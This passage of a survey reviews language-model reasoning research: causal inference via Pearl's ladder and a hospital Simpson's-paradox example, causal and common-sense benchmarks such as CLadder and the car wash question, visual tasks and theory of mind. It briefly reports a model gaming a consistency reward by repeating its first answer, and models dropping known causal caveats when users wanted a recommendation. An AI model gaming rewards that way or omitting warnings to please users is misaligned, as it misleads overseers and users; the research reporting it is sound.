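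Dong and colleagues argue that training on data can never produce fully reliable logic, since a system that reaches 100% accuracy has no errors left to learn from. That holds only if training scores just the final answer, and developers can score the explanation too. They also point out that a model cannot give a probability of 100% to both "all A are C" and "some A are C" as the next line of an argument, although both follow. But a person who writes one of these conclusions has not denied the other, because choosing what to write next is different from judging what is valid.

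Their data do show that a right answer is weak evidence of sound steps. This matters less where a program can check each step and reject the faulty ones, but much everyday reasoning can't be checked this way. Song and colleagues cite studies in which models contradicted their own ethical judgements when a question was slightly reworded or asked in another language, and no program can determine which answer to reject.

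## Causal inference

Much of the everyday reasoning that no program can check is about causes. For example, when treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, somebody has to decide whether the treatment is harming them, and the hospital's records may not contain the answer. In 2017, Lake and colleagues listed causal models of the world among the things neural networks lacked, and in 2026 Anand and colleagues still listed weak causal grounding as a weakness.

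Most work on the subject uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual.

### Pearl's three levels

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients with the same illness, 100 mild cases and 100 severe. The doctors treat 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
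|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |

An association is a pattern in what people observe. In the hospital's records, 50% of treated patients recovered, compared with 70% of untreated patients. Such rates are written P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among the cases where x holds. An insurer needs the rate for treated patients to forecast how many of them will recover under the hospital's current practice.

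A question about an intervention asks what would happen if somebody set a variable from outside, and its notation is P(y | do(x)). The totals make the treatment look harmful, yet recovery was 10 points higher with treatment in both groups. Severity is a confounder here, because it makes doctors more likely to treat a patient and also makes the patient less likely to recover. Half the patients are mild and half severe, so treating everyone would give a recovery rate of

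0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%,

and treating no one would give 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. If z stands for severity, the general formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The observed rate among treated patients averages the same two group rates, weighted by the mix of patients the doctors chose to treat. Because 80% of the treated patients were severe cases, the observed rate is 50%. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) places it at the second level, together with confounding.

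The formula is right only if severity came before the treatment and nothing else confounds the comparison. A second hospital could have an identical table even though its doctors chose whom to treat by tossing a coin and recorded severity a week later. In that hospital the treatment made patients worse, with 80 of the 100 treated patients becoming severe, compared with 20 of the 100 untreated. Treating everyone there would give 50% recovery, and treating no one would give 70%. The two hospitals should therefore make opposite choices, even though their tables are identical.

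A counterfactual question is about a particular case, such as whether a severe patient in the first hospital who was treated and recovered would have recovered without the treatment. Pearl's notation is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have followed from x, given that x′ and y′ happened. Out of 100 severe patients, 40 would recover if treated and 30 if untreated. If the treatment never harms anyone, the 30 are all among the 40, and the chance that she would have recovered anyway is 30 in 40, or 75%. If it instead saves 40 patients who would have stayed ill and harms 30 others who would have recovered without it, the chance is zero. The recovery rates are consistent with any probability from zero to 75%.

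Even a perfect randomised trial would not narrow this range, because no patient is both treated and untreated. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for making the reasoning of AI agents auditable, therefore recommends answering such a question with the range and naming the evidence that would narrow it.

### The argument that text is not enough

Several writers argue that a model trained on text can never leave the first level. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls leaving it a "mathematical impossibility", which more data or a bigger model cannot change. Bai (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*. They reason that data from one level do not determine the answers at the next, and that text is observational data because the model reads it without changing anything in the world. A model trained on text can therefore learn what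 tends to go with what, but not what would happen if somebody acted, and still less what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

The first step is correct, as the two hospitals show. But as Bai states, the lower level cannot answer higher-level questions only from its own data; it also needs causal assumptions from outside the data. Anyone who knows that severity came first and was the only confounder can calculate the 65% from the first hospital's records. So the question is whether a model can get such assumptions from text.

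A language model can learn about cause and effect from text, even though it only reads passively, because many of the people who wrote the text had run trials, repaired engines or changed a recipe and then reported the results. For example, the sentence "we assigned patients at random, and 65% of the treated group recovered" gives the model the result of an intervention it did not perform. Writers also describe mechanisms and explain why doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, which provides the assumption needed to adjust for severity of illness when estimating the drug's effect. A medical student who has only read about a drug can likewise know that it works.

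Bai argues that a model has absorbed how people write about causes and reproduces the pattern, which Bai calls mimicry rather than causal inference. On this view, reinforcement learning and search only improve the imitation. The theorem does not establish this claim about how models reach their answers. If a model correctly gives opposite answers for the two hospitals, and keeps doing so with new numbers and stories, it has the capacity for causal inference, even if the process is called mimicry.

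The argument also assumes that the model learns only from text. Reinforcement learning on code lets a model change a program, run it and see what happens, and an agent can run an experiment in the middle of a task. The results are level-two data, and the theorem does not prevent a system from learning from them.

Text covers only what people have already found out, so it cannot reveal how a new machine or an unstudied disease works. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, report that GPT models often infer causes where there are none. One explanation they offer is that writers mark causal links with words such as "therefore" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. Some Qwen models instead fail to infer a cause even when the context contains enough evidence.

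*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) takes a more favourable view of training on text. It argues that language models infer causal structure by induction without using Pearl's formulas, probably by tracking which changes in circumstances make a difference to the result. This is plausible for structure within text, but it leaves open how well that structure matches the structure of the world.

A theorem may also support the view that neural networks can go beyond association. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) cites work by Richens and Everitt (2024) that links reliable prediction under a wide range of interventions to having a causal model. If this link holds, a system that keeps predicting well as the interventions vary is not limited to association. No finite test can prove this about a system, but tests can provide evidence for or against it.

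### CLadder and its shortcuts

The best-known test is CLadder (Jin et al., 2023), a program that generates yes-or-no questions at all three levels. It picks a causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which), one of ten question types and a set of probabilities. It then turns these into a question in English, such as one about smoking, tar deposits and cancer, and computes the correct answer. GPT-4 scored 62% and the first LLaMA model 44%, where guessing gives about 50%. Jin et al. concluded that language models might still be far from reasoning reliably about causes.

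Reasoning models now regularly score above 90%. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that this is poor evidence of causal reasoning. Many questions about the average effect of a treatment can be answered without the causal graph, by comparing the first two percentages in the text and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, got 87% of answers right across all the question types after training on superficial features of the wording and numbers. Four open language models that had scored between 52% and 64% all passed 80% after training on 2,000 questions and 94% after 16,000. They improved at about the same rate, although the largest had about ten times as many weights as the smallest, which would be surprising if they were learning to reason.

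Clarke and colleagues also deleted the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions. Without this information, a question has no guaranteed answer, as with the two hospitals. Yet the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Models that scored high on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with similar phrasing.

Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models were trained on CLadder questions, which have been copied into many public repositories, and learned the patterns. Nobody can check this without access to the training data. Scores would also have risen if the models had simply improved, and an earlier study by Pacchiardi and colleagues had rated CLadder among the tests least open to such shortcuts. The experiment with missing graphs is also weaker evidence than it seems. When simply comparing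 two percentages nearly always gives the right answer, a careful person without the graph would also do well by assuming that there was no confounder. The main fault is that few of the questions seem to contain a reversal like the one in the hospital's figures, so a model could score well with or without causal reasoning.

### Removing the familiar names

A model may also answer a question about smoking and cancer from what it has read about them, ignoring the numbers in the question. Yu and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Caliper* by replacing the variables in CLadder questions with X₁, X₂ and so on, while keeping the numbers and causal structure the same. They gave five open models with 3.8 to 14 billion weights 1,500 questions, 500 from each level. Average accuracy fell by 7.6 points on the interventional questions, from 61.8% to 54.2%, and by 2.7 points on the counterfactual ones. It did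 not fall on the associational questions, where the models had already been guessing.

The change in accuracy depended on the story. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 on questions about smoking, but rose by 8.8 points on questions about water. That pattern supports Yu and Zhou's interpretation, because the training text contains strong opinions about vaccines and smoking. Larger models also lost accuracy. Nine open models with 70 billion weights or more lost 6.7 points on average. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 3.2.

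These results show that the small models relied on familiar words, but reveal little about how well a model can reason when it can work through the steps. The task takes several steps of arithmetic, but Yu and Zhou took each model's answer from its first token, so only DeepSeek-R1 could write out the steps. The renaming also damaged some questions. In one, "Will drinking coffee increase the chance of ringing alarm?" became a question about whether "X₂ coffee" would do so, while the figures still referred to people who "drink coffee". Yu and Zhou reply that the gap disappears on CLadder questions that use invented words from the start, which suggests that clumsy grammar is not the main cause. But the models scored close to chance on those questions, so renaming could hardly lower their accuracy.

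The same paper reports much larger drops, averaging 29.6 points for the nine bigger models, when every noun is replaced with a symbol such as X₁ in CRASS, a multiple-choice test of everyday "what if" questions. People would probably show a large drop too, because the answers depend on everyday knowledge of things like glasses and stone floors, and nobody can say what would happen if an X₁ fell on an X₂.

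### Counterfactuals with something hidden

Many tests meant to measure counterfactual reasoning measure intervention instead. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai et al., 2025) gives the example of asking a model to add 27 and 62 in base 9 instead of base 10. The model finds the answer, 100, by changing the base and calculating. A true counterfactual question depends on an unknown fact about what happened, which the solver must work out first. Pearl's method has three steps: abduction (infer the hidden facts from what happened), intervention (change the one thing in question) and prediction (work out the result).

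One of their word problems shows the difference. Ravi orders six catering trays at $68 each, with 14% off the food and an unstated service fee per tray, and pays $353.88 in total. What would 11 trays have cost?

1. Abduction: six trays cost $408, or $350.88 after the discount. The remaining $3 is the fee, so it is $0.50 per tray.
2. Intervention: change the order to 11 trays and keep the price, discount and fee the same.
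3. Prediction: 11 trays cost $748, or $643.28 after the discount, and $5.50 in fees brings the total to $648.78.

In the interventional version, the problem states the fee, so the solver can skip the first step. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of the interventional problems and 68.6% of the counterfactual ones, while Llama 3.3 70B solved 95.1% and 82.2%. Vashishtha and colleagues also wrote short computer programs with a hidden input. The model saw a program's output for one visible input and had to say what the output would have been for another. Models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 25 to 40% of their accuracy when the input was hidden.

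Part of that loss is unrelated to abduction. Several hidden values can often explain the same output, so the counterfactual question may have several correct answers, and the strict score requires all of them, while the interventional question has only one. The models also could not run the code. Vashishtha and colleagues count trying every possible hidden value as a failure of reasoning, but for a model with a code tool it would be a sensible method that takes a few lines of code.

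They then tried to teach the skill to three small Qwen models, using only programs with simple if-else branches. They trained one copy of each model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for giving exactly the right set of answers. The table gives the percentage of exact answers for the largest model, which has 7 billion weights.

| Type of program | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
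|---|---|---|---|
| If-else, as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer if-else | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Three hidden inputs | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Reinforcement learning on programs also improved the models' scores on the word problems, while imitation did not. He et al. found a similar contrast on longer data-structure problems. According to o4-mini's grading of the written steps, the models trained by reinforcement usually followed the right plan but then made arithmetic mistakes. This is encouraging for the claim that training can supply the missing skill. But 8.1% on while loops is still very poor, and o4-mini scored 74.4% on the same programs without special training.

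### Checking a model against itself

Writing counterfactual questions with known answers takes a lot of work. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes double counterfactual consistency, a check that needs no answer key. The model answers a question, changes the question and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. For example, a shop with three boxes of 12 eggs has 36 eggs. Adding a fourth box would make 48, and removing it should bring the total back to 36. The model passes if its first and third answers agree.

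Lin and colleagues used the check as a measurement, a filter and a reward. As a measurement, it gave different results from accuracy. On school arithmetic, most models were right more often than they were consistent, which they take as a sign of memorised answers. That may be part of the explanation, but a model also has more chances to make a mistake in three linked answers than in one. As a filter, the method discards a response that fails and prompts the model again, which took about four attempts on average. As a reward, it trains the model to be consistent.

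The tests covered six small open models. On arithmetic problems with an added condition, both the filter and the reward helped substantially. On altered programs, the Llama models improved and the others got worse. On standard arithmetic problems, there was little or no gain over showing the model a few examples. The Qwen models did better when the prompt contained only instructions than when it included worked examples of the three steps.

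Rewarding consistency alone is unsafe because a model can achieve it by repeating its first answer. Lin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a small Llama model for longer than usual, and they recommend stopping early. Running the three steps as separate calls, so that the last one cannot see the first answer, would prevent this but take more compute. The method does not test counterfactuals by Vashishtha and colleagues' definition, because nothing is hidden and the model does not need to infer anything about the original case.

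### Knowing when the evidence is too weak

The tests so far give the model a causal question to answer. In ordinary work, someone first has to notice when the evidence cannot support a causal claim. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether four commercial models do this, using six stories about companies that had adopted AI. In one, staff took 40% less time to write reports after the adoption, but the company had improved its workflow at the same time. Okumura gave each model the same figures with two requests, one for an academic examination of the data from a causal perspective and one for advice on what management should do. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem such as a confounder or reverse causation.

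| Model | Academic request | Request for advice | Advice, after a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The reminder, which Okumura tested in a separate run, was one sentence asking the model to reconsider its judgement in terms of causal relationships. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one story, in which the user asked how to judge the matter. In the other five stories, the user wanted a recommendation or help justifying one, and only one response in 200 was cautious.

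The academic request told the models to think about causes, so their high scores there are unsurprising. The scoring is also open to question, because Claude Opus 4.7 graded every response, including its own, and Okumura checked only 50 of them by hand, though the two agreed on 90% of those. Nobody gave the task to human consultants, who might also leave out the caveats when a client has already decided. Still, these objections can't explain so wide a gap. The models could identify the confounders but usually left them out when asked for advice. This unreliability would matter more to a company than a few points on CLadder, because users who don't ask about confounders are the ones who need the warning.

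### Agents that run experiments

An agent that can experiment can learn what causes what in a system without having read about it. *CausaLab* (2026) and several similar environments generate a new hidden system for each test, so remembered facts about the world don't help. The agent knows the variables and has to find out which ones affect which. A later section covers agents that explore unfamiliar games.

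In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models from five vendors through 6,727 tests in which each variable has a random string for a name. The model must identify the direct causes of an outcome and the size of each effect. It has a budget for observing cases and for setting variables to compare two groups, which uses more of the budget. Telling direct causes from indirect ones is the hard part. If a heater warms a kitchen and the warmth makes dough rise, then turning up the heater makes the dough rise, but the heater has no direct effect. To establish this, the model has to vary the heater while holding the temperature fixed.

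The agents rarely ran properly controlled experiments. In the tests with linear effects, none did at any budget except the largest, where only 15% of the runs included one. The success rate still rose from 17% to 78% as the budget grew 125-fold, mostly because agents could test more variables. Liu and colleagues traced each wrong answer to the evidence the agent had gathered. Of the errors they could classify, they attributed 94.4% to the design of the experiments. In the tests with nonlinear effects, the figure was 84.5%.

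A further experiment supports that diagnosis. When Liu and colleagues gave a mid-range commercial model the results of well-controlled experiments, it found the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. With the same amount of data from badly controlled experiments, it found them in 9. So the model could interpret good evidence much better than it could collect it. Adding a five-step procedure to the prompt got three models to run controlled experiments, which they had never done without it, but they still did not match stronger models. Basic statistical tools helped several families of models considerably.

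But the results also suggest a weakness in analysis. In 80% of the linear runs for which the researchers had stored the observed cases, the agent had enough data to identify the direct causes but failed to build a suitable estimate. No variable in these systems is hidden, so the agent could reasonably have started with an ordinary regression of the outcome on all the other variables at once, a standard undergraduate method that many texts cover.

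Few published tests cover the strongest models of late 2026. The most relevant is *CausalDS* (July 2026), which gives agents causal problems in data analysis. In one of its rankings, GPT-6 passed 96.1% of the tasks, compared with 81.4% for Claude Opus, 81.0% for GPT-5.5 and 78.7% for Gemini. The margins of error are wide (65.4% to 91.0% for Opus), and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 came first in a second ranking. *CCRV-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on images. The models recognised causal relations already visible in a picture fairly consistently, but were less reliable at predicting the effects of a change.

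Scores on causal discovery tests also need a baseline. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and includes a program that guesses causal links at random. Where many variables affect one another, random guesses identify a fair number of real links, so a score near that level is not evidence that a model can discover causal links.

### Proposed research

Zhao and colleagues' survey, from September 2026, is about causes in particular situations, such as whether smoking caused this patient's cancer, as opposed to whether smoking causes cancer in general. They propose five steps:

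1. Build tests from practical records, for instance in healthcare and construction, and from the logs of agents on tasks that take people days or months. Some tests should measure whether a model's causal analysis leads to better decisions.
2. Test more families of models on more kinds of causal question, and score the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.
3. Assemble a single training set that covers causes described in text, the effects of actions and counterfactuals, with detailed reasoning for each example.
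4. Find out why models see causes that are not there.
5. Give more attention to interventions and counterfactuals, on which there are still few tests.

The first step would best show how much these weaknesses matter, since almost all existing tests of this kind draw on news, Wikipedia, stories or questions about common knowledge. It is also the most expensive, because the true cause of a building delay, for example, is seldom recorded, and experts would have to agree on it. According to the survey, researchers have hardly tried reinforcement learning on these tasks, although a program can check the answers to many of them.

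## Common sense about objects, space and people

In ordinary conversation, people leave out most facts because they expect the listener to know them already. Common-sense inference means filling in these unstated facts, whereas most tests of causal inference state the facts that the solver needs. Suppose a woman emails a friend that she has dropped her phone in the bath and will ring him from the office tomorrow. He concludes that her phone no longer works, that the office has another one, and that there is no point in texting her tonight.

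Common sense uses both factual recall and logic but is different from either. Answering "Does water damage phones?" takes factual recall. Concluding that a phone is damaged from "water damages phones" and "the phone fell in the water" takes a small step of logic. A friend who is told only that the phone fell in the water also has to think of the fact about water at the right moment, without being asked.

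### The car wash

In February 2026 a question spread across social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a follow-up test, only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

The reasoning takes four steps, and the question leaves two of them out:

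1. The aim is a clean car.
2. A car wash can clean a car only if the car is there. (Unstated.)
3. If the owner walks, the car stays at home. (Unstated.)
4. So the owner has to drive, however short the distance.

Once somebody has written down steps 2 and 3, a simple logic program can do the rest. The hard part is picking those two facts out of everything a person knows about cars, washing and walking. Step 3 is an instance of the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 while trying to express common sense in logic. A full description of an action has to list everything the action leaves unchanged, and that list has no natural end. The distance, the only number in the question, also makes it resemble a more familiar question about whether a short trip is worth taking the car. The usual answer to that question is to walk.

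### Why common sense is hard to measure

A good test of common sense asks questions that can be answered only by knowing a fact the question doesn't state. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed the Winograd schema challenge in 2012 as such a test. It uses pairs of sentences that differ by a word. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both, so the reader has to know that things fit only inside larger things. By 2019, language models trained on thousands of similar sentences answered about 90% of the questions correctly. Few researchers took this as proof of common sense, partly because some of the answers can be guessed from word associations.

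HellaSwag, a 2019 test, became a standard measure for language models. It describes the start of an everyday scene and offers four endings, one written by a person and three generated by a program. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) deleted the scene or replaced it with mock-Latin filler, and more than 65% of the models' choices stayed the same. Those choices don't show that the models inferred anything from the scene, since the models may have been choosing the ending that reads most naturally by itself.

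Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd challenge, counted 139 common-sense benchmarks in a 2023 survey: 102 in text, 18 with images, 12 with video and 7 in simulated physical environments. He found that flawed questions were common and that many parts of common sense had no test at all, and he concluded that there was no reliable way to measure how much common sense a system has. Some flaws are hard to avoid because common sense relies on default assumptions, and a careful reader can usually imagine an exception. For example, people normally need to drive their car to a car wash, but the owner may have left it there yesterday. Unless people also take the test, its designer cannot tell whether models got a question wrong because they misunderstood it or because the answer is debatable.

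### Scores on everyday questions

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions meant to be trivial for people, five for each of 20 kinds of trap. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat mended. Another asks whether somebody whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the total of 300 answers per model implies three.

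| Model | Correct answers | Questions right on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 24% |

The models did worst on two kinds of question, averaging 40% on each. One kind hides a physical constraint, like the boat question. The other involves a wrong vantage point, such as trying to see one's own roof from a window underneath it. The average for physical constraints understates how well the better models did, because it includes two versions of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, that both scored zero. The other six models averaged about 53%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 73%.

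Extended thinking raised the overall score by about three points. Tang reports that it also lowered scores in some categories and suggests that the models overthink. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on naive physics, for example, but with five questions and three runs, that is a difference of four answers out of 15. The main weakness of BrainBench is that no people took it. On three of the questions, every model failed on every run, and without human answers nobody knows whether those questions are good.

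SimpleBench covers newer models and has a human baseline. It has 213 multiple-choice questions involving space, time, social situations and trick wording, and each model answers all of them five times, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 76.4%, and in 2026 Claude Fable scored 81.9%, against 83.7% for people. The SimpleBench page that reports this last figure is still titled *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. But the human score comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions, so the 1.8-point difference is well within the margin of error, and later models may have closed it.

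### Removing the constraint

A model that always recommends driving gets the car wash question right without thinking about the car. Li and colleagues therefore paired each question with a near-identical one in which the constraint no longer applies. If the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, the sensible answer is to walk. They wrote 100 such pairs, most of which differ by only a word or two, and five people rated each version of every question. They then measured how often ten models chose the action that the constraint requires, first with the constraint in place (p₁) and then without it (p₀). The difference,

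S = p₁ − p₀,

is what they call selectivity. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always drives scores 0.

| | Chooses the constrained action when it is needed | Chooses it when it is not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

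All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a present one. An ordinary test contains only questions with the constraint, so it overstates the ability of such models. To put ordinary accuracy and the paired measure on the same scale, Li and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on the two versions, which gives (1 + S)/2. Ordinary accuracy exceeds this average by half the difference between the two error rates, p₀ for applying an absent constraint and 1 − p₁ for missing a present one. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on ordinary accuracy, with a perfect score, but fourth on the paired measure.

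Nine of the ten models were less selective than the people, but the comparison favours the people, because their own ratings decided which pairs went into the test. The models also still had trouble with constraints like the one in the car wash problem, where some object has to be present. They chose the right action 73% of the time under these constraints, compared with at least 92% for every other kind. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the average model correctly recommended driving in 46% of its answers.

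A second experiment shows what may be going wrong. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred "walk" to "drive". They did the same for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that understood the constraint would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, each model's preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for the coffee shop, and the constraint only shifted the whole curve towards driving. Six of the seven recommended walking to the car wash at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the question right mainly because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

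In this experiment, the models had to give their preference immediately, without writing out any steps, so it measures something like a first impression. It still fits the paired results well, since in both the constraint is only one of several influences on the answer, although it should determine the answer by itself.

### Knowing a fact and using it

A model that recommends walking to a car wash may not know that the car has to be there, or may know it and fail to use it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations. They wrote 1,145 requests that assume something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under the sea, and included numbers that could prompt a calculation. A model passed only if it pointed out the impossibility and did not go on to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7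 passed 54.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5%, while eight of the twelve models passed less than 30% of the time. Models failed more often on requests with more numbers.

Wu and colleagues rewrote the questions until a strong model failed them and kept only the ones it failed, so these percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. No people took the test.

Wu and colleagues also found responses that mentioned the problem and then carried on as if it did not exist. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of the questions, and it noticed the problem and declined on only 27.1%. Wu and colleagues took all such responses from four models and asked each model about the underlying fact without the task. Each model recognised the impossibility more than 90% of the time. They conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the task suppresses it. This is convincing for these responses, but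 a model that has just mentioned a problem obviously knew something about it. They did not repeat the experiment on responses that never mentioned the problem, and some of those may reflect real ignorance.

Even if a model has the relevant knowledge, a reminder may not be enough to bring it out. Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction to check first whether the task was feasible substantially raised the pass rates of the two models they tried it on. But all of their requests are impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. When Li and colleagues tested similar instructions on their pairs, the instructions mostly made the models more cautious without helping them tell when caution was appropriate. Only one of twelve combinations of model and instruction improved selectivity, by 0.04. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource was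 missing hardly changed its answers when the constraint applied, but made it 31 percentage points more likely to act on the constraint when it did not apply.

The effect of a reminder also depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly all 100 times when the prompt contained only a short reasoning template. When the same template was placed inside two longer prompts like those used in commercial products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

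### Looking at pictures

People use much of what they know about objects and space by looking. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2026) tested models on ActiveVision, a set of 17 visual tasks with five pictures each. The tasks, none of which can be done at a glance, include following one rope through a tangle, counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph, and finding the shapes that match a template. A program generates each layout, so the correct answer is known exactly, and an image model then redraws the layout to look like a photograph.

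Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% (9 of the 85 pictures) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Raising GPT-5.5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting multiplied the cost per picture nearly a hundredfold but raised the score only from 2.4% to 10.6%. The models tended to undercount, especially in crowded pictures. When tracing a path, they usually went wrong within the first two steps, and when comparing two panels, they usually reported no difference.

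Tools closed part of the gap. Claude Fable 5 reached 50.6% as an agent that could write and run its own image-processing code. Each picture took about 14 minutes and cost $7.63. The code worked best on tasks that mainly required measuring and matching shapes. It often failed on realistic textures, where a shadow on a hedge could be mistaken for a path through a maze, and the agents did not notice the mistake in the pictures their code produced.

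In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on what people infer from a scene at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or why somebody has stopped running after a bus. The test has 522 questions about images and silent videos, and an answer counts only if it meets every point on a list written by the question's author. Twenty people scored 93.1%. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and only 6.6% without the pictures. Gemini 4 Argon has since taken first place on Scale Labs' leaderboard with 55.4%, a lead well within the margin of error.

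| Kind of question | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened before, or will happen next | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% |
| Space and physical feasibility | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% |
| People and their relationships | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% |
| Patterns and implied changes | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

The human scores are high partly because Guo and colleagues kept a question only if all the reviewers agreed on the answer. They discarded 85% of the questions they started with. This selection doesn't explain why the models do so much worse, because the reviewers were judging whether the answers were clear to people and were not looking for questions that models get wrong.

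### Whether these are failures of reasoning

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. They attributed 53% to errors of perception, such as misjudging which way a person was facing or whether one object would fit beside another, and another 41% to errors in inferring what the picture did not show. They attributed only 5% to reasoning in the narrow sense, meaning that the model drew a wrong conclusion from the right facts.

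The boundary between the first two groups is not sharp. In about half of the 41%, the model missed a decisive clue that was visible in the picture. If these cases count as perception failures, perception's share rises to about 74% and the 41% falls to about 20%. But a clue is decisive only to someone who knows what to look for. An adult who sees a toddler near the top of a staircase checks whether the gate is shut, because the adult knows that toddlers can fall down stairs. A model that misses the open gate may therefore have failed at perception or at common sense, and the picture and the wrong answer are not enough to tell which.

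Letting models look more closely at pictures helps to separate errors of seeing from errors of spatial reasoning. When Guo and colleagues ran four models as agents that could crop and enlarge the pictures, total failures on 388 of the questions fell from 944 to 759. Missed clues fell from 154 to 110, so the models had missed some clues because they had not seen them clearly. Depth mistakes, in which a model judged two things to be next to each other in space because they overlapped in the picture, hardly changed (102 to 101). The best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, reached 59.3%.

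These failures count as gaps in reasoning under the loose definition that most surveys use, but most do not under the stricter one, because the model never had the right premises. ActiveVision is best read as a test of sight. It uses pictures that no short description can capture, so nobody can test whether a model would answer correctly if given the facts in words. A model that sees these pictures poorly can still reason well from text. The distinction matters a great deal for choosing a remedy, but hardly at all to someone who needs a robot to move safely around a child.

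### Reasoning about other minds

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to other people and to understand that theirs may differ from one's own. In the classic false-belief test, Ana puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to his coat. The child is then asked where Ana will look when she comes back. A child who understands what Ana believes will say "in the drawer", even though the keys are now in the coat. Children usually begin to pass at about four. In other versions, the child has to say what somebody will think is inside a mislabelled box, or what another person can see from where they are standing.

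Song and colleagues describe rapid progress on these tests. GPT-3 mostly failed them, GPT-4 still struggled with some, and by 2024 GPT-4o and o1-mini solved many of the standard ones. But small changes to the wording caused large drops in performance. In one standard test, a woman who has never seen a bag of popcorn before reads its label, which says chocolate, so she will think it holds chocolate. In a 2023 variation, Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent so that she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would expect chocolate, apparently because it had learned how stories of this kind usually end.

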